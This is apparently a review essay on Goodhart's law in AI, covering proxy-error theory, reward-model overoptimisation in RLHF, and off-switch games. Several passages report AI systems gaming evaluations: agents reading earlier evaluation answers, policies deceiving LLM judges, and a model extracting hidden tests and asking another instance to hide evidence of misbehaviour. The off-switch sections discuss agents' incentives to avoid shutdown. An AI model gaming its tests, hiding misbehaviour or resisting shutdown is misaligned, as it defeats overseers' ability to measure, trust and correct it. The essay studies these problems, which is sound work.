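The two papers define "strong" Goodhart differently. With the heavy-tailed error in the table above, average V falls from 0.77 to 0.02. This is strong Goodhart in the 2024 sense, because over-optimising is harmful. It is only weak under the 2025 definitions, because average V only returns to 0, while V can be far below 0. A claim that strong Goodhart is likely may therefore mean either that optimisation will lose its early gains or that it will produce the worst possible outcome.

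### When the error depends on the value

Critics of these theorems attack the independence assumption most. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa gives the example of smiles, which normally indicate happiness but would no longer do so in a world with far more lifelike models of people than actual people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally a good guide to its quality, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In both cases, features of the option itself cause the large error, so the error doesn't behave like random noise.

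If the error in an estimate depends on the option's true value, strong optimisation can do much worse than choosing at random, even if every estimate is unbiased. In an example from Thomas and Kwa's follow-up to their post, good options have no error, while a bad option with value V has an error of either V² − V or its negative, with equal probability. For example, an option worth −10 scores either 100 or −120, which averages to −10.

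In the example, large positive and negative values are exponentially rare. A score of 100 can come from an option worth 100, which almost never occurs, or from an option worth −10 and a lucky coin toss, which is also rare but far more common. The options that score above 100 are therefore worth about −11 on average, and this average falls without limit as the cut-off rises.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which V is never negative and averages 1, and the error tends to be largest when V is close to 0. In one version, options that score above 10 have an average V of about 0.14, and those that score above 100 average about 0.0001. This is strong Goodhart by either definition. Surprisingly, V falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter, because in this model only options with an even smaller V can then produce a very large error.

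Dependence between the error and the true value can worsen the outcome even when it makes the proxy more accurate. A comment on Thomas and Kwa starts with a true value V that is standard normal and an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2. In this case, average V grows without limit as selection on the proxy gets harder. The comment then removes the error from every option with V above 1 or below −1. The best options now have perfect estimates, but they lose the large positive errors that helped them reach the top, so almost all the highest scores go to mediocre options, which still have errors. The comment gives the limit of average V as 0, but it is actually 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre options.

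### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) describes a more concrete way for error to depend on value. In their model, designers care about many features of the world but mention only some of them in the objective, and there are no random errors. The philosopher Sven Neth restates the model in *Against Proxy Optimization* and examines what it proves.

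A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature. V rises with every feature, while U rises with the mentioned features and does not depend on the rest. Each feature has a lowest possible value. Resources are finite, so a state is feasible only if its resource use, which also rises with every feature, stays within a limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser reaches the state with the highest U, every feature omitted from U is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing U, then spend the freed resources on a feature included in U. That would raise U, so the original state could not have had the highest U.

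Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). V is x + y, and a state is feasible if neither feature is negative and 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32, so V is about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the designers set U = x.

Suppose the world starts with happiness x = 3 and beauty y = 3, where V is 6. At first there are spare resources, so the optimiser can raise happiness without reducing beauty, and V climbs to about 6.58. After that, more happiness requires less beauty. The optimiser continues until x is about 4.25 and y is 0, where V is only about 4.25. Someone who saw only the early improvement would have had good reason to trust the proxy.

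In the 48-hour target for doctors' appointments, advance booking was the omitted feature.

The result depends heavily on the cost function. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post calls the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the model assumes that improving any feature always uses up resources. But some changes improve several things at once. For example, a cure for a common disease makes people happier and also frees money for other things. The assumption is most reasonable once an optimiser has made all the improvements that don't use up resources, which is also when harm would begin.

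Driving omitted features to their minimum doesn't always make the world worse than it was. If x and y both start at 2 in Neth's example, optimisation raises V slightly, from 4 to 4.25. To address this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under a technical condition called compactness, V can end up below any chosen level if some omitted feature can go low enough. Neth objects that the feature may not be able to go that low, and that compactness excludes every V with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

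He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If so, an optimiser that reaches the highest U makes the world worse than it was at the start. The condition holds when the example starts at 3 and 3, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails when the example starts at 2 and 2.

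Actual Balance is easier to judge than a condition about tails, because people can ask whether the world would be worse if something they left out of the objective disappeared. For things like clean air, the answer is clearly yes. But Actual Balance concerns only the final state. The model doesn't determine how soon V starts to fall, or whether a real optimiser would ever get that far. As Neth notes, the optimiser may also lack the control needed to drive the omitted features down.

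### How general are these conclusions?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down V for such a system, so nobody can know how heavy the tail of the error is. The objective leaves many aspects of human preferences unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. They think the error is unlikely to have a thinner tail than V. They conclude that there should be a limit on how far anyone optimises these systems, since developers can't tell in advance where optimisation becomes harmful.

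They are right that the breaking point is hard to find in advance. In the heavy-tailed table and in Neth's example, V rises before it falls, and the turn can't be detected from U. But not knowing which case applies is no reason to assume the worst one. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, yet they still treat relative tail thickness as the main factor. The results don't support this for strong Goodhart in the 2025 sense. When errors are independent, V falls back only to its average even with the heaviest tail, and in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example with dependent errors, a lighter tail makes V fall faster.

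The omitted-variables model supports their conclusion better because it explains why large errors would go together with low value, as the worst outcomes require. An objective for a general-purpose system is bound to omit things people care about, and a capable system could trade many of them away. How bad the result is then depends on how much the system controls and how far the omitted features can fall.

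Turner doubts that imperfect objectives generally lead to disaster. He thinks his brother cares about him in an imperfect, human way, but expects that his brother, as a superintelligent dictator, would still treat him well. This expectation would be wrong if every flaw in an agent's values ruined the outcome under enough optimisation. Turner adds that a sensible agent would not rate a vast number of plans and carry out the highest-rated one, because it would know that this procedure selects for errors. The brother example is an intuition about a case nobody has observed, and Turner now considers his presentation of the argument somewhat confused. His point about procedure is stronger, because all the theorems above assume an optimiser that keeps increasing U.

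Neth reaches a more limited conclusion than Maier and his co-authors. Optimising a proxy may improve things for a while, so he suggests stopping when V starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. Karwowski and colleagues propose a form of early stopping for reinforcement learning. Neth's version doesn't require anyone to measure V exactly, but someone has to be able to tell whether it is rising or falling, which is hard if the damage takes years to appear or has several possible causes.

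Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, but he offered a hint about what they might be. An AI that maximises smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, which contain no happiness. An AI that maximised true happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, though only a tiny fraction of the possible number. In this example, maximising the proxy U produces nothing of true value V, even though the best option by V scores fairly well on U.

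Later work has supplied part of what he asked for. Thomas and Kwa give precise conditions for selection to succeed or fail when value and error are independent, though their theorems don't cover every distribution. Neth gives a sufficient condition for harm when an objective omits something that competes for resources. In Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, value and error are dependent, and work on that case so far consists mostly of constructed examples. Applying any of these results to a real system also requires some knowledge of V where U is very high, which is where designers usually have the least data. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest measuring how common heavy-tailed proxies are in practice.

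## Has this been measured in trained AI systems?

Since 2022, several groups have optimised language models against an imperfect proxy and found that the true value rose and then fell. The pattern is common but not universal. Recent work has also shown that a trained model can produce outputs that get wrong scores from the measure used in place of V, which makes some of these results hard to trust.

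An experiment of this kind needs a proxy U for the system to optimise, a separate measurement that stands in for V, and a way to vary the optimisation pressure. The stand-in for V is the hardest of these to obtain, because anyone who could easily measure V would train on it directly.

With language models, the proxy is usually a reward model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from their choices to score any response. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

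A bad response can get a high score for two reasons. Selection favours responses that the reward model overrates, even if the language model has no information about the scoring. Alternatively, the system may work out how it is scored and break the rules of the task to raise its score. Researchers call both "reward hacking", but evidence that selection amplifies the reward model's errors is not evidence that a system deliberately games its test.

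### A reward model in place of people

The usual design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as V. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies.

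The team then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the one with the highest U wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-n depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Taking the best of 1,000 responses amounts to about 6 nats, and the best of 60,000 to about 10.

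Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in V over the starting model followed one curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α determines the early rise in V and β the later fall. Under best-of-n, V peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, V peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats, with a gain of 1. This corresponds to taking the best of about 150 responses. Taking the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75, and at 24 million the gain is zero.

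The team found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later ran the experiment up to 60,000. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve over this range, but much weaker evidence for its shape far beyond it.

With larger proxies, V peaked higher and fell more gently. More data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it was better to begin with, but V peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between U and V was nearly the same. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable optimiser exploits a proxy more, though it comes from only two sizes of model.

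The fall in V rules out the benign case, in which more selection keeps raising V. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces responses unlike any that the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. This explanation is plausible, but heavy-tailed errors could also make V fall, and the curves alone aren't enough to identify the cause. The team did not expect deliberate manipulation from models this weak, and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of it.

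The larger limitation is that the experiment treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, whereas human labellers sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. In Yudkowsky's terms, the experiment measures the gap between U and the formal target T, and assumes there is no gap between T and V.

### What later experiments changed

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that replacing the reward model with one trained on newly labelled data reduced overoptimisation each time, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

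How much optimisation a proxy can bear depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work this out for a simple model in which the true values of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats, then:

gain in V ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

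Here p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The distance limits the gain until K exceeds the logarithm. After that, the amount of data limits it, and further optimisation brings no more gain. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, which in best-of-n sampling means comparing about ten times as many responses.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the peak gain in V fitted the square root of log M very closely (R² = 0.992), while a straight line in M fitted badly (R² = 0.571). Plain log M fitted almost as well as its square root (R² = 0.990), and a statistical test could not distinguish the two, but under either fit the peak rises very slowly with data.

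The theorem sets an upper limit on V but doesn't predict that V will fall. Its proof uses a posterior mean as the proxy. Like the shrunken estimates in Smith and Winkler's remedy, a posterior mean is right on average for whatever the optimiser picks, but real reward models have no such guarantee. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak using the gold scores, which a developer would not have, and selected among existing responses without training a policy.

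An imperfect proxy does not always make V rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount, which does no harm because the ranking stays the same. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and co-authors in which V can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

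*Better Call Reward* (2026) found something close to an immediate fall in V in a model trained on legal reasoning. The study is useful because V was the accuracy of the answers against known labels rather than another model's ratings. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, U rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. Over the whole run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples fell by 43 percentage points, and the answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

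At step 45, the model had moved less than 0.01 nats, according to the approximate figure in the training log. Gao and colleagues had warned that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal, and that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. A limit in nats that was safe in one experiment may therefore be useless in another.

### Fooling the gold model

Many developers now use language models as judges, and some of these judges reason in writing before giving a score. A better judge might be a safer proxy.

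Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with a large reasoning model as the gold judge and smaller judges trained to imitate it. When the smaller judges did not reason, the gold score again fell as U rose. When they did reason, the trained policies earned very high gold scores.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that this apparent success came from a formula the policies had learned for deceiving the judges. The formula also deceived the gold judge, so a graph of U against the gold score would not have revealed the problem. It worked on a public benchmark with a different judge too, where a small model trained this way beat the baseline in about 90% of creative writing comparisons and ranked above several much stronger models. The result shows that a synthetic V is reliable only while the optimiser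 can't fool it. It doesn't show that the policies intended to deceive, since they learned the formula through ordinary trial and error.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found nearly the opposite about reasoning judges. On a fixed set of stories, their reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately did. But the judges that answered immediately trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold rating (an Elo score, as in chess) of a policy trained with one reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a policy trained with an untuned version of the same judge had reached 542. The untuned judge was right only 60% of the time on the fixed test, compared with 83% for the tuned one.

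The two studies differ in many ways, but in both, the more successful judges worked the same way as the gold judge. The gold judge reasoned before answering in the study by Liu and colleagues and answered immediately in the one by Raychev and colleagues. Some of the successful judges' apparent advantage may therefore come from resembling the gold judge rather than from judging better. Raychev and colleagues also trained their two kinds of judge by different methods, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive.

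It seems clear that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how a proxy will behave under optimisation. A policy in training produces new responses, and a few large errors in the proxy's scores for these matter more than many small errors on the test responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also found that a policy can learn slowly from an accurate reward model if the model gives most responses similar scores. This can happen even with the true reward, so a poor result after a fixed amount of training doesn't always mean that the policy exploited an error.

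### Small worlds with a known V

Researchers can avoid doubts about the gold model by specifying V themselves. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues did this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using small artificial worlds such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. They drew two reward functions at random, used one as V, and made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. They then varied how strictly the agent pursued the proxy U instead of acting at random.

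V rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how the worlds and proxies were generated, so we can't use it to estimate how often real systems will fail. The proxies contained no sampling error and the agents had no scorer to deceive, so the harm came entirely from pursuing a somewhat wrong objective.

Their explanation is geometric. Each policy can be represented as a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These points fill a solid with flat faces, and U and V each increase fastest in some fixed direction. An optimiser that starts inside the solid moves in U's direction, which also raises V as long as the angle θ between the two directions is below 90°. Eventually the optimiser hits a face and has to slide along it, which still raises U but may lower V. Each new face turns the path further from U's direction,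 so the risk of lowering V grows with optimisation pressure.

This leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers know that θ is at most 30°. If the path along a face is 50° from U's direction, it is at most 80° from V's, so V is still rising. If the path is 70° from U's direction, it could be 100° from V's, and V could be falling. The optimiser should stop when U's gain per unit of distance drops below its original rate times the sine of the largest possible θ. For 30°, that is half the original rate.

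The rule prevented the fall in every case they tested, but it gave up large gains in V. On the 70° path, V's direction might also be only 40° away, in which case V is rising quickly and stopping prevents it from rising further. The table averages their results over two ways of setting the optimisation pressure.

| Environment | Mean true reward lost | Median true reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random worlds | 10% | 0.1% |
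| Trees of choices | 21% | 9% |
| Grids | 30% | 21% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 43% |

The rule usually lost almost none of the reward in random worlds, but near a cliff it typically lost over two-fifths. It also needs a reliable upper limit on θ. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result may be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, and recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

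### Cheating on the test

More capable systems have begun to game their evaluations, which Gao's team thought their own models were too weak to do. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports both gaming and ordinary selection error in one project, which used a language model to judge self-improving agents. The selection error came from overfitting. The developers tuned the judge on 15 directories of code until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. The gaming occurred in early runs, when some agents had access to files of earlier evaluation results and read the answers there. One agent's recorded reasoning referred explicitly to the expected answer.

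A third case from the project lies in between. A change to an agent's prompt made its explanations echo the judge's phrasing, and the pass rate for those explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The agent broke no rule, and selection on the judge's score could have produced the change without any intent to game the judge.

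A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, most clearly shows how cheating affects a headline figure. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

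| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. METR considers none of the three robust. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond what the test can measure reliably. The usual method has a problem too, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

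These figures show a system exploiting its test, which random scoring errors can't explain. They don't show V falling as optimisation pressure increases, because METR had no way to vary that pressure. METR points out that the amount of cheating may depend partly on the wording of the prompts and tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

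METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to cheat much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

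## What changes when an AI treats its objective as an estimate?

In those experiments, the trained systems pursued a fixed score and had no way to represent that the score could be wrong about a response. An agent that is uncertain about its objective can represent this, because it treats U as only an estimate of V.

Treating its objective as an estimate need not, by itself, change what an AI does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that maximises expected value and can't learn more about its objective behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average objective. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that people value lever A and a 40% chance that they value lever B. If it never finds out which, its best policy is to pull A every time. Armstrong (2019) discusses a similar case in *When Goodharting is optimal*.

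Uncertainty about the objective changes an AI's behaviour only if something else changes too. The average of the objectives it considers possible might differ from the proxy the designers would otherwise have written, the AI might plan to avoid risk, or it might be able to learn from a person before it acts.

### A thousand variables that might matter

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, explores the first possibility in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). His agent has a budget of 1,000 to invest in 1,005 variables, which all start at 0 and can only go up. Investing an amount b in a variable raises it to √b, so each further unit raises it by less than the last. Humans care about 105 of the variables. The agent knows five of these and knows that the other 100 are among the remaining 1,000.

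If the designers tell the agent to maximise the average of the five known variables, it invests 200 in each. Those five rise to about 14.1, and the others stay at 0. The same failure occurs in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete objectives.

Suppose the objective is instead the average of all 105 variables that humans care about. The agent can't calculate this, but it can calculate the expected value. Each of the 1,000 unknown variables has a one in ten chance of mattering, so raising it counts a tenth as much as raising a known one. At the best split, an extra unit of investment adds the same expected value everywhere, which happens when the unknown variables are at a tenth of the level of the known ones. If the known ones are at x, the budget requires:

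5x² + 1,000 × (x/10)² = 15x² = 1,000

So x is about 8.2, and each unknown variable reaches about 0.82. Two-thirds of the budget now goes to variables that the first agent ignored.

Armstrong then assumes that human value is fragile, meaning a world could lose most of its value by losing just one of the things people care about. He represents this by making V the minimum of the 105 variables instead of their average. The agent now raises all 1,005 variables to the same level, about 1. Skipping a single unknown variable would raise the others by only 0.05% and create a 10% risk that V is 0.

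| Objective | Each known variable | Each unknown variable | Average of the 105 | Minimum of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the known five | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The large effect of uncertainty in the second row depends on the square root. If a variable rose in direct proportion to the investment, a unit spent on a known variable would always be worth ten spent on an unknown one. The agent would then put the whole budget into the five known variables, just as it would if it didn't know the others existed. With the minimum, it would still treat all the variables alike.

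The two agents also differ when some variables are "stiff", Armstrong's term for those that take 40 times as much investment to reach the same level. Suppose 50 of the unknown variables are stiff, and people care about roughly five of those. The agent that maximises the expected average raises the known variables to 8.3 and the ordinary unknown ones to 0.83, but the stiff ones only to 0.02. The agent that maximises the expected minimum raises every variable to 0.58, putting about two-thirds of its budget into the stiff ones.

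Both agents have the same beliefs about which variables matter, so this difference comes entirely from the assumption that value is fragile. If that assumption is wrong and V is really the average, the cautious agent achieves 0.58, while the other would have achieved 1.15.

Armstrong reports that the cautious agent neglects the stiff variables when there are only a few, in the hope that none of them matters, and treats all variables alike once about 40 are stiff. But at his stated cost of 40 times that of the other variables, the agent should treat them all alike even if only one is stiff. The reported behaviour fits a cost of 1,600 times, which results from dividing a stiff variable's level by 40 instead of multiplying its cost by 40. At that cost, 50 stiff variables would lower every level to about 0.11.

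The model's main weakness is its assumption that the agent starts with a list of everything people might care about. Armstrong acknowledges that such a list would be hard to make, and that a real agent might not know whether people want a variable to be high or low. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong (2021) concedes that the Goodhart problem will always remain if key variables are missing. For example, if an AI's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no function of the two will make it optimise for happiness.

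Assuming that V is the minimum makes the agent cautious, but it also makes an omission worse. Suppose there is a 106th thing people care about that isn't on the list, so it stays at 0. If V is the average, the omission lowers V by about 1%, but if V is the minimum, V is 0 whatever the agent does with the other 105.

### Instructions as evidence

Armstrong's agent also starts with the right probabilities. A real agent would need a source for them, and one obvious source is what its designers told it. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, imagines a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point per turn. Its designers add a 100-point penalty for running over a baby. The robot goes around the baby and smashes some vases, which the designers also valued but had forgotten to mention.

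The robot's designers could add a penalty for vases, but they would always leave something else out. Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as one example of things it shouldn't crush. Suppose it learns from labelled examples that people value about one in six unfamiliar objects, at a tenth of the value of a baby, so crushing a valued object loses 10 points. A route that loses 9 points for time and crosses two unfamiliar objects has an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. In his example, this is the best route available.

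People may also misjudge how much they have left out. In a second version, they would in hindsight value one object in three, but they first tell the robot that they value one in twelve. After some breakages, they revise this to one in nine, then to one in six, and stop there. The robot notices that their corrections always fall short, raises its estimate to one in three on its own, and picks a route that risks only one object.

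Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, objected that an AI that never resolves this uncertainty could waste vast resources on things people don't value, and might resist their attempts to replace it. Armstrong accepts some waste to avoid a worse failure. He describes the approach as a way to avoid disaster rather than to find the best objective.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns the same idea into a rule of inference. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so she gives it no penalty. A robot that takes her reward function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

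The robot should instead ask what Alice might have wanted, given that she chose this reward for places without lava. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to truly good behaviour in the situations she had in mind:

P(U | V) ∝ exp(β × average V of the behaviour that U produces in training)

β is how good the robot believes Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible V, given the U she chose. Alice doesn't need to be able to write V down. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, assumes only that she knows it implicitly.

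For example, suppose Alice can choose between a reward that keeps the robot off the grass and one that sends it across. The first leads to training behaviour that is worth 2 more to her than the second if she dislikes grass, and 2 less if she likes it. If the robot starts out undecided and β is 1, then when Alice chooses the first reward, the robot's belief that she dislikes grass rises from 50% to e²/(1 + e²), or about 88%.

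Because there is no lava in training, a reward with a lava penalty produces the same behaviour there as one without it. Alice's choice of reward therefore doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. The robot becomes confident about the terrain she tested and remains uncertain about the rest.

The researchers tested this on grid maps by measuring how often the robot entered a lava cell. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava.

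In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but its reward had never depended on lava. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other, so a robot that took the reward literally could mistake lava for its goal. A robot that used inverse reward design allowed for the possibility that Alice might have meant either sensor, so it went to a target that both recognised. It reliably avoided lava in these simple versions.

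A harder version had no indicator for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and its reward came from 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava when its reward was a direct function of those numbers. Both the literal robot and the uncertain one did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could label a lava cell as the target.

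The robots in these experiments avoided the lava because they planned for the worst case across a sample of plausible reward functions. Inference alone would not have been enough, because if lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average is 0, and a robot that maximised expected reward would treat it as harmless. As with Armstrong's minimum, the caution comes from how the agent uses its uncertainty.

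Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Their method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features the robot observes, and it can't be expected to work unless one of those sums is a good approximation to V. If the robot saw each terrain as a mixture of red, green and blue, for instance, probably no weighted sum of the three would approximate V well. The method also assumes that Alice's mistakes are random, which wouldn't be true of a designer who always forgets the same kind of thing.

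The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies this approach to hand-written rewards. A reward for average traffic speed, for example, could lead vehicles to block motorway slip roads. The method trains a policy on such a reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and changes the reward only where it was wrongly high. On benchmarks for reward hacking, this did substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone.

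### Why an uncertain agent would accept a veto

Access to a person who knows more about its objective can also give an agent a reason to let people stop it. Without such a person, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, so most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* studies this with one robot, one person and one possible action. The person knows the action's value to her, V, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

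- It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth V.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth V, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), this is an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a utility function, V, that only the human knows. The robot's only goal is to make V high.

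A person who judges perfectly will allow the action when V is positive and stop it when V is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth the average of V or 0, whichever is higher. If the robot's belief about V is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this average is:

μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The table gives the results for an action that the robot expects to be worth 1.

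| Standard deviation of belief | Chance that the action is harmful | Average harm if it is | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.004 |

The robot gains from leaving the off switch to a perfect judge, because the judge prevents all the harm and blocks nothing good. The gain is the chance of harm times the average harm when it occurs. In the first row, this is 0.31 × 1.28, or about 0.40.

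The robot would also defer to the person even when it expected an action to be bad. If μ were −1 and σ were 2, acting would be worth −1 and switching itself off would be worth 0, but proposing the action would be worth 0.40, because the person might know that the action is good.

This depends on the person's choice being linked to V. If the switch were triggered by lightning instead, and lightning were equally likely to strike whether the action was good or bad, the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch exposed.

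The gain also depends on uncertainty, and nearly disappears in the second row. It would keep shrinking as the robot became more certain of its estimate, even if the estimate was wrong. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach a similar conclusion with a robot that learns V from a person's choices, such as which of two risottos she prefers. They allow for a person who sometimes chooses wrongly, and show that the robot must be uncertain about her utility to leave its off switch alone.

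### When the judge makes mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, study a person who makes the wrong choice with some probability. If that probability is ε whatever the action is worth, then with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, deferring is worth:

(1 − ε) × 1.40 − ε × 0.40

This exceeds 1, the value of acting at once, only if the person is wrong less than about 22% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is about 0.4%, which few human judges could meet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is an unreliable judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

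Mistakes matter less if people make them mainly when little is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* models this by supposing that the person allows an action of value V with probability π(V) = 1/(1 + exp(−V/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable judge. If β is 1, she allows an action worth 3 about 95% of the time and one worth 0.1 only about 52% of the time. For normal beliefs, the gain from deferring is then:

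σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term measures how closely her approval follows V, and the second measures how much the robot would lose if her vetoes were random. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.56 − 0.35 = 0.21, so deferring is worth 1.21. She errs about a fifth of the time. If her errors were just as frequent but unrelated to the stakes, deferring would be worth only about 1.03.

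Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that distrusts all its evidence can't tell which action is worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

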